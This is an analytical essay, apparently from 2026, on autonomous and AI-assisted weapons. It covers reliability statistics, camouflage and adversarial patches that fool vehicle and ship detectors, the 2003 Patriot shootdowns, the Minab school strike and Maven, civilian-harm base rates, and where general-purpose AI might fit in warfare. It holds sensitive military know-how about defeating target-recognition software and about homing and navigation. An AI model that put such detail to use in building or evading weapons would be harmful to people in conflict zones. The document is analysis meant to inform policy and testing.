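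(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Thirty trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the weapon fails once. If each live shot cost $1 million, 30,000 of them would cost $30 billion. Testers therefore rely heavily on simulation, but success in a simulator is good evidence only if the simulator resembles the war in which the weapon will be used.

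The formula does not depend on how simple the weapon is, so a crude seeker needs as many clean trials as a sophisticated one if testers can judge both only by their results. Simplicity reduces the number of trials needed when it lets engineers work out what the weapon will do by reading its rule, or when it means that fewer conditions affect the result.

The trials also have to be independent. Running fixed software on one picture 30,000 times amounts to one trial, and running it on 30,000 pictures of the same tank on the same sunny afternoon is only slightly better. Richard and colleagues list independent, repeatable trials among the assumptions that AI agents weaken, because each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it and an early error carries forward. If testers treat related errors as independent, they will be more confident than the evidence allows.

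The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test, and a large number of trials may include few in the conditions that matter. If 30,000 clean trials include only 300 at night, the bound for night attacks is 1%, a hundred times the bound for all the trials together. If no trials took place in snow, there is no bound for attacks in snow.

### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

A Dutch experiment measured how much a change in conditions can lower a detector's performance. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They measured how well it found and correctly named vehicles using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Its score was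 lowest, at 54.1, when the camouflage was branches and foliage.

The pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and most of the camouflaged vehicles were still in plain view. The hard part was telling similar types apart. The seven types in the camouflage test included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, so confusing two types could mean confusing friend and enemy.

Stein and colleagues recovered a good part of the loss by using an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9 without hurting performance on uncovered vehicles. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, apparently because the detector learned to recognize partly hidden vehicles. The experiment used one detector and only 303 camouflaged test pictures, so the exact figures may not hold for other software. The researchers also knew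 that camouflage was the problem. An army can prepare for camouflage because every army uses it, but it cannot retrain a detector for a change that nobody has anticipated.

An enemy can push the failure rate far above the 3/*n* bound, because the bound holds only if failures occur at random. Suppose a classifier fails on one picture in a million. If the enemy finds out what is in that picture and paints it on every truck, the classifier will fail on every truck.

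Researchers have shown that such patterns are not hard to make. *MEC-Patch* (2026) presents patches meant to deceive visible-light and infrared cameras at the same time. In every scenario tested, detectors either missed targets they had previously detected with high confidence or became much less confident. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes tests of ship detectors against uncrewed boats with a printed patch on the hull, designed to hide the boat or make it look like a harmless vessel. The researchers fit the patch to two detectors and then try it on a third, since a real attacker may not have the defender's software. They also check whether the detector detected the boat without the patch, so that they don't attribute to the patch a miss caused by bad weather.

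Militaries have little data for testing this in the field. *AutoDetect* (2025) calls for large, representative military datasets that include physical patches, which it says are slow and difficult to make. Pentagon rules only partly fill the gap. The general instruction on testing emphasises continuous, automated tests with reusable scripts, and according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the expectations specific to AI come from supplementary guidance. Reusable scripts are good for checking that an update has not broken something that used to work, but they are of little use for testing against a trick the enemy has just invented.

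The directive on autonomous weapons is more demanding, requiring weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. The reprogramming requirement is sensible because the enemy will find something that the testers missed. But when a weapon is reprogrammed overnight, some of the test results that justified trusting it no longer apply.

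Predictability also helps the enemy. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warned that an adversary could find and exploit the weaknesses of simplistic AI. Flares exploit this kind of weakness in heat-seeking missiles. They wanted several different models to do the same job, so that one trick would not defeat them all. But the detectors in the recent experiments were far from simplistic, and patches still fooled them. More complicated software does not remove the weakness, and it gives commanders more behaviour to predict.

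### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The failures described so far came from recognition software that nobody can fully interpret. The Patriot air defence system had a different problem in Iraq in 2003, when American units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is complicated, but its computer sorted objects in the sky by criteria that people had written in advance.

Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in more crowded air, and Hawley considered the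 same logic too "brittle" to handle ambiguous objects there. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the semi-automatic mode, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on the automatic one.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Patriot's computer identified such missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. The Tornado had just begun its descent, its path met the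 criteria, and it did not reply. The crew fired in self-defence. Both men aboard the Tornado died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found eight groups of contributory factors, the first of which was the classification criteria. These were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on those Iraq was known to have.

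Several other things also had to go wrong:

- The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. An encrypted reply would have prevented the attack.
- The battery could have used a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, which is not the same as automatic mode.
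- Planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account when they wrote the procedures for returning aircraft.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The board estimated the time available for the decision at about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more accurate, though the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

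US Central Command's investigators reached a milder conclusion. They blamed the failed friend-or-foe equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, near Karbala, electromagnetic interference made the system report a nonexistent ballistic missile, in Hawley's account. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's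 seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Central Command's somewhat different account, as summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident because the others agreed. The centre then ordered two launches. The summary did not explain how they confused a plane with a much faster missile, but the false track in Hawley's account would. Central Command disciplined no one. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought it unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

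The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the Iraq war "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped every one. But by Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements by American units (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was well suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war in Iraq. It recommended more operator control, better sharing of information between air defences, repairs to the friend-or-foe system and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

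The shootdowns also bear on whether people can trust a tested weapon within its known limits, since those limits protect people only if the operators know about them. Hawley found that Patriot tests had already shown that the system could misclassify objects. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

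### Predicting the software and predicting what it hits

Patriot's rules were predictable to a programmer. If an object descended steeply towards the radar and gave no reply, the computer would report an anti-radiation missile every time, and investigators could explain afterwards why it had done so. The result of ordering the launchers to be made ready was equally predictable. But nobody on the ground predicted that the next object to meet the criteria would be a British aircraft with a hidden electrical fault.

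Predicting what a weapon will hit requires knowing what its software will do, what the weapon may encounter, and how often. There were about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had misclassified just one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would have displayed about ten false missiles, and a missile symbol on the screen would have been wrong more often than right. Over empty ocean, a weapon using the same rule with the same error rate might never hit friendly forces.

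The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 60 Patriot units deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even very rare failures could kill. If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and a rule that failed once in a million observations would have had a better than 90% chance of making at least one mistake. In practice, units did not observe every sortie and their observations were not fully independent, but the order of magnitude is right. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

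The landmine is the extreme case of a weapon that works predictably but has unpredictable effects, because its fuze is almost perfectly predictable and its victim may be anyone. A commander who calls a weapon predictable may be thinking of the fuze, while the people living nearby are thinking of the victim. The Pentagon's directive lists human error, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of a weapon's failure, so the Tornado's destruction would count as a failure under it.

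Newer equipment has not removed the problem. In a case closely resembling that of the isolated Patriot battery, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy Super Hornets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles on 22 December 2024 and fired on both. One crew ejected, and the other aircraft had a near miss, Task & Purpose reported. Watchstanders did not clearly understand which of the ship's identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the ship had taken no part in planning the strikes, that the watch was changing, and that a helicopter landing had reduced its radar coverage.

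Pilots make such mistakes too. In 2003, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy battery. After American F-15s went down over Kuwait in March 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Kuwaiti fighters were suspected of shooting them down, though the investigation was still open (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Giving the decision to a person therefore does not make the outcome predictable either, although a pilot is unlikely to repeat one mistake in 60 places at once, as faulty software can.

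This weakens the claim that commanders can be held responsible only for what they foresee. People are often responsible for what they should have foreseen, and the Army had test results that pointed to the danger. Responsibility for the loss of the Tornado was spread among those who wrote the criteria, planned the routes, shipped the radios and trained the crew, and simpler software would not have made one person solely responsible.

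Some remedies fit the principle that weapons should be simple. Tighter criteria would have ruled out more friendly aircraft without making Patriot any more intelligent, and a safe corridor needs only a map. Other remedies require the system to interpret more, for example by combining several radars and noticing that a "missile" took off from a friendly base. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about complex systems, such as how they behave within a bounded mission. The same approach would suit simple weapons. Testers could certify a seeker for a stated area, season and density of civilian traffic rather than as reliable in general, and a commander who wanted to use it outside those conditions would have to ask for new tests.

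## Whether more intelligent weapons would spare more civilians

A landmine is about as simple and predictable as a weapon can be, yet it will blow up a school bus as readily as a tank, which counts against the view that simple weapons are the responsible choice. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, bases his defence of autonomous weapons on this point. In CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, he sees "no moral high ground" in a mine that cannot tell a bus full of children from Russian armour, and says the real choice is between "smart weapons and dumb weapons". Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* gives a fuller version of his argument, in which he calls refusing technology that could lead to better results "an abdication of responsibility".

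Luckey is right that if an army is going to mine a road anyway, a fuze that ignores buses is better than one that doesn't. But his argument is weaker when other options are considered, because it compares the smart mine only with a simpler one. An anti-tank missile that an officer aims at a particular tank needs less intelligence than Luckey's mine, and it is unlikely to hit a bus unless the officer mistakes the bus for a tank. The army could also leave the road alone. Most governments have given up anti-personnel mines by treaty, though the treaty doesn't cover mines meant for vehicles. An army that trusts its mines to spare buses may also lay them on roads where it would never have laid simpler ones.

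Anduril has been more cautious than its founder. After Luckey made the same argument in a 2024 talk, a spokesperson said he had not meant that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own, according to a TechCrunch article reposted on Slashdot. Luckey also says all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch for a human operator. But a mine that spares the bus and destroys the tank does kill on its own, so his example requires more autonomy than his company was willing to defend.

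### Twenty military vehicles among a thousand

The benefit of better recognition depends on how many civilians are around. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are military. A classifier finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It marks 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones (2% of 980), so even with these low error rates, about half of the vehicles it marks are civilian.

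The table compares it with two improved classifiers and with a pressure fuze, on the assumption that all 1,000 vehicles are heavy enough to set off the fuze.

| What does the recognising | Military vehicles marked, of 20 | Civilian vehicles marked, of 980 | Military share of everything marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure fuze | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Classifier with 2% false alarms | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
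| The same classifier, but finding every military vehicle | 20 | About 20 | 51% |
| Classifier with 0.2% false alarms | 19 | About 2 | 91% |

Even the first classifier is far better than the fuze, which is Luckey's point. The third row shows that finding more military vehicles barely helps civilians. Cutting false alarms to a tenth saves about 18 civilian vehicles.

If *b* is the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the share of those that the software finds, and *f* its false alarm rate, then

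military share of marked vehicles = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The result depends heavily on *b*. If half the vehicles are military, as they might be near the front, the 2% classifier marks 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so 98% of its marks are right. If only two in 1,000 are military, the figure falls to 9% with the same software. A manufacturer who advertises one accuracy figure for all conditions therefore tells a buyer very little. Overall accuracy can even be actively misleading. On the original road, the 2% classifier labels about 97.9% of vehicles correctly, while a program that called every vehicle civilian would score 98%.

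This is a good argument for putting more intelligence into any weapon that picks its own targets near civilians. It fits the principle if avoiding buses is part of the weapon's task, and the law of war makes it at least part of the attacker's task. But the example treats every military vehicle as a lawful target and every civilian vehicle as protected. The law protects military ambulances, and a civilian pickup carrying a mortar crew into battle may be a lawful target. One of the 19 correctly marked trucks may also be parked against the wall of a clinic.

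### How accurate the software is

Most of the figures needed to fill in such a table for real weapons are missing. The best-known ones concern Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which Palantir builds, and they come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times, citing those data in March 2026, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The Brennan Center describes what seem to be the same data as results for tanks, which is a different measurement from an average over all objects, and gives about 60% in good weather and 30% in snow. Neither account gives a false alarm rate, the figure that matters most to civilians. The data are also at least two years old, which is a long time in image recognition, so they are a poor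 guide to what Maven could do in late 2026.

Stein and colleagues' experiment with camouflaged vehicles is newer and better documented. It measured how well software finds and names military vehicles, but it did not test how often software mistakes a tractor for one.

In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. Designers often plan to make a weapon safe by having it attack only when its confidence is high, but that rule would have prevented few of this program's errors.

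Ukrainian manufacturers have more recent experience but less formal data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works for large offensives in which the targets are in the open. Missing a target loses the army an opportunity but usually doesn't harm civilians, so his estimate is better evidence about usefulness than about safety. His company's practice bears more directly on safety, because Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike with an operator "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that Air Force Times interviewed also leaves that decision with an operator.

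Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology ethics and a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked about Anduril's products in Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act*: "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" He added that nobody really knows without being able to test the system. No such rates appear to be public for the Altius, the Harpy or the V2U. Luckey's smart mine could plausibly tell a tank from a bus, since the two differ in weight, shape and sound, but outsiders cannot verify how well actual products perform.

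### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, gives six reasons why robots might eventually follow the law of war better than human soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. It may have better sensors than human senses. It has no anger or fear. It need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. It can combine more information faster than a person can. And a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes, which might deter some crimes.

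The first reason is the strongest. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding closer has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a frightened family, and a wrong guess may kill the soldier or the family. A robot can let the car approach, because if there is a bomb, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property when there was no need. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

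These numbers are bad, but they mostly describe men on patrol among people they had come to hate. They are weak evidence about the officer who picks a target from a satellite picture or the pilot who bombs it, whose mistakes usually have other causes. Arkin also compares how soldiers have behaved with how robots might behave in the future. The same paper repeats S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Historians doubt Marshall's figures, but if they are even partly right, soldiers are often reluctant to kill, and a robot without fear would also lack that reluctance.

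His example of scenario fulfilment is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. A machine unaffected by stress would have judged the airliner's course correctly. But a lack of emotion doesn't prevent errors when designers make a machine's criteria too broad, as happened fifteen years later when a Patriot battery misidentified the Tornado and the crew, believing the system, shot it down.

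Arkin is more careful than many who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says machines could come to outperform people at obeying the law, "but not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. He had in mind war between states, not the counterinsurgency that most armies were then fighting. The unsolved problems he lists include telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight. He supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards.

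### What a camera cannot settle

Human Rights Watch gave the best-known reply to Arkin in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may understand at once what is going on, where a machine might register two armed people and a third running at it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly argues that a weapon acting on a general description of a target cannot account for everything relevant to whether an attack is lawful. Both organisations repeated their call for limits in November 2026, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

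A person's legal status often depends on something that an image does not show. A man with a rifle in a field may be a farmer, since farmers in many countries carry rifles to guard their animals. The law lets soldiers attack a civilian only while he takes a direct part in the fighting, so whether they may attack this man depends on what he is doing, and perhaps on what he was doing ten minutes ago. A classifier could recognise the rifle every time without helping to answer that question. Surrender and injury raise the same difficulty.

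People misread context too. By several accounts, Iraqi tanks approached the Saudi town of Khafji in January 1991 with their turrets pointing backwards, the defenders took this for surrender, and the tanks then opened fire. So the reply shows only that a machine's high score in recognising rifles or tanks is no evidence about how well it reads context, not that humans read it well.

Proportionality is even harder. The roboticist Noel Sharkey divides it into two problems. The easy one is choosing the bomb and the angle that will do the least harm around a target, which software does well. The hard one is deciding whether the target is worth that harm. Arkin's governor solves the easy problem but needs someone to supply numbers for the hard one. The US military uses such a number, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the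 Fog of War* (2025) borrows this threshold for its test of language models against targeting law. A program can easily enforce a limit of, say, three expected deaths, but a person has to decide that three is acceptable for a given target and four is not, because sensor data can't settle that question.

Arkin's standard, that machines should break the law less often than soldiers do, also faces a philosophical objection. In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from military targets much more easily if they were kept to narrow settings. But he argues that treating them as ethical whenever they beat the human average depends on the controversial view that only the overall outcome matters. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the law as requiring each attack to distinguish military objectives from civilians and satisfy proportionality.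 A good overall record therefore doesn't excuse a commander who orders a strike on a wedding. Sparrow concludes that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, though still strong enough to support a ban.

These replies refute the idea that a weapon becomes lawful once it recognises things well enough, but they don't address the claim that better recognition saves lives. They apply to any weapon that chooses people to attack, including simple ones such as mines, which can't recognise surrender either. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

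### The school at Minab

Better recognition in the weapon also does not help if the error comes earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Other counts of the dead run as high as 175.

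As far as anyone outside the Pentagon can tell, the weapon worked. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, but a wall had separated the two for years, and satellite pictures from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, and nobody who chose targets saw the note. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

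Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who blamed people and stale data. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises the review's findings, but its headline overstates them. Officials had listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some personnel expected it to flag inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that,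 as of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and AI's part in the strike was unresolved.

The strike is a hard case for the principle, because a missile that flies to a coordinate is simple and does only what it is told. But the strike is also only weak support for smarter missiles. A camera and a program that recognised playgrounds, similar to Galliott and Scholz's design, might have turned the missile away in its last seconds. But the school had its own website, and an analyst had noticed it seven years before. Automatically comparing the target list with public maps, as some targeting experts now want, would have given people days to find the mistake without requiring any intelligence in the weapon.

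Someone would have had to read the result. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026), and Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence. By November Palantir was presenting itself as a protector of civilians, which TIME covered in *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

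### Better narrow AI or general intelligence

Ordinary engineering can reduce false alarms in the bus and tank problem without general intelligence, through more varied training pictures, better cameras, or a second look from another angle. Requiring two sensors to agree could also help a great deal, and each sensor's software would still be narrow AI doing a single task. Suppose a camera and a radar each find 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2% of civilian ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both would wrongly flag only 0.04% of civilian vehicles. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, the pair would mark about 18 military vehicles and, on average, less than half a civilian one. The true gain would be smaller because real mistakes are never fully independent. A long metal trailer, for example, may fool both sensors.

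Recognising protected symbols and checking a coordinate against a list of schools are also narrow tasks. The farmer, the mother and the man with his hands half raised are different because there is no fixed list of features to train on. A general-purpose model has learned a lot about how people behave, and it may well interpret such a scene better than a tank classifier could. That is a reason to test such models, but it doesn't yet show that one could do the job from a moving drone, at dusk, against people who want to deceive it, when a false alarm could kill someone.

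An army can deal with that problem outside the weapon, by leaving such decisions to a person or by keeping weapons that choose their own targets away from places where the decisions come up. It can do either with fairly unintelligent weapons. Protecting civilians is therefore a good reason to give weapons much better narrow recognition than a landmine or a radar-seeker has, but little reason to put a general-purpose model in a warhead.

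### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

Total harm to civilians is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm from each. Software that recognizes targets better reduces the average harm, but it can also increase the number of strikes. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to check them was declining. These figures count targets processed, not strikes, but if strikes also rose fivefold, the average harm from each would have to fall by more than 80% for total harm to fall.

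The same thing happens in the road example, where the improved classifier wrongly marks about two civilian vehicles in every 1,000. If the improvement leads an army to search ten times as much traffic, the number wrongly marked will return to about 20. The army will also find 190 military vehicles instead of 19, so fewer civilians will die for each military success. But the classifier will wrongly mark 18 more civilian vehicles than if the army had not expanded its search.

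Under the proportionality rule, more precise weapons can also lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose a commander will accept up to two expected civilian deaths to destroy a rocket launcher, and there are ten launchers in a town. With the old bombs, each attack would probably kill five civilians, so the commander attacks none of the launchers. With a more precise weapon, each attack would probably kill one, so the commander attacks all ten, and about ten civilians die who would otherwise have lived.

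Whether that is worse depends on what the launchers would have done, and on what the army would have used without the precise weapon. If the army would otherwise have shelled the town, the precise weapon saves many lives. Arkin points out that Human Rights Watch itself had called using precision-guided bombs in cities close to a moral obligation. More strikes in the first week might also shorten a war. These arguments are reasonable, but each depends on facts about a particular war that are rarely available during it.

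Evidence from recent wars is suggestive at best. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, and that critics blamed overreliance on AI for mistakes and unnecessary deaths. The White House maintained that every target was legitimate. The Brennan Center notes that media investigations found Israeli forces in Gaza had not sufficiently corroborated targets that AI recommended. Neither case shows how many civilians would have died with slower methods, and no published study seems to have measured the effect of targeting software on total civilian deaths.

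A useful study would need the number of strikes, the software and weapon used in each, and a reliable count of the dead. The Pentagon could collect most of this, but officials told The Intercept that the nine people left at its civilian protection centre are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

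## Whether war needs general-purpose AI, and where

An army can teach a weapon to recognise buses without giving it a general-purpose model. The principle rests on the wider claim that nothing a weapon does requires such a model. One can test this claim by checking how well software built for each task of war performs in 2026. A task needs a general-purpose model only if narrow software fails at it and the general-purpose model succeeds. If both fail, the task should stay with people.

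### Five tasks, from homing to planning a campaign

Homing takes the least intelligence. Many missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation, which uses the line of sight from the missile to its target. If that line keeps the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. If the line rotates, the missile turns the same way, with a sideways acceleration of

*a* = *NVω*,

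where *V* is the speed at which the missile closes on the target, *ω* is the rate at which the line rotates (in radians per second), and *N* is a constant that engineers usually set between 3 and 5. With *N* = 4, a closing speed of 600 metres a second and a line rotating by one degree a second, the missile turns at about 42 metres per second squared, or a little over four times the acceleration of gravity. A flare can still draw the seeker away from its target, but the remedy is a better seeker. The ability to summarise reports or write code would add nothing.

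Navigating without GPS is harder, but it is still a narrow task. A drone can estimate its position by adding up its own accelerations, but small errors build up quickly. A constant error *b* in the accelerometer puts the estimate off by about ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so an error of a ten-thousandth of gravity grows to about 180 metres after ten minutes. Software can correct this by comparing the ground below with stored pictures or terrain heights, as cruise missiles already did in the 1980s. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS write that AI navigation aids are now routine in Ukraine. Snow, open water and heavy bombing can all defeat the comparison, because the surface has no features or no longer resembles the picture, and a general-purpose model would face the same problem.

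Whether target recognition needs general-purpose AI depends on the target. Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine too. In Operation Spiderweb, according to Just Security, the drones that attacked Russian airfields could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision. Large aircraft parked on an airfield are among the easiest cases, since their shapes are known and few civilians are nearby. Camouflage makes recognition much harder, but in the Dutch experiment better training pictures recovered much of the loss. No such detector can judge what an armed man is doing, and no published field test seems to show a general-purpose model doing so reliably from a drone, so for now that judgement needs a person.

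An algorithm from the 1950s, the Hungarian method, can match a swarm's drones to targets, even though twenty drones can pair off with twenty targets in more than two billion billion ways. If someone scores each possible pairing, the algorithm finds the best overall assignment in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones, which means thousands of steps for twenty drones. The difficulties are setting the scores, since someone has to decide how many trucks a rocket launcher is worth, and dealing with jamming, which can leave different drones with different information.

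There is little public evidence on how swarms perform under such conditions. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon has tested groups of robots for more than a decade, but one Navy series, SWARM, put about a dozen boats through very simple manoeuvres, and another, LOCUST, used choreographed ones. Narrow methods are probably enough for coordination, though these trials don't prove that the methods would work in combat.

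Planning a campaign is the one task on this list where narrow software clearly falls short. Such software can schedule convoys or choose flight paths, but a campaign plan has to connect these to a political aim, the enemy's likely reactions and many written reports. In the 2018 speech in which he rejected weapons with general AI, Robert Work said the Pentagon wanted "narrow AI systems that can compose courses of action", Defense One reported. As of 2026, the most flexible software for this is the large language model, which is general-purpose.

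General-purpose models are useful for planning campaigns, but it is hard to call them necessary, because officers planned campaigns for centuries without them. A model's ability to draft a plan also doesn't show that the plan is any good. The models could become necessary if an enemy used them to plan so much faster that human staffs could not keep up.

### How intelligence moves out of the munition

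Of the five tasks, only planning gives much reason to use a general-purpose model, and planning happens at headquarters. There are also practical reasons to keep a large model out of a munition. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes of memory before it processes any images. An attack drone would need a computer that could hold the model, and would destroy that computer on impact. A server can use the same model for every attack and give it far more information than one drone's camera provides.

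The work then divides roughly as follows.

1. Drones, satellites, radars and people send reports to a common program.
2. The program works out which reports concern the same object, puts the object on a map and suggests what it is.
3. It ranks the possible targets and matches each with an available weapon.
4. An officer approves an attack, unless the army has removed this step.
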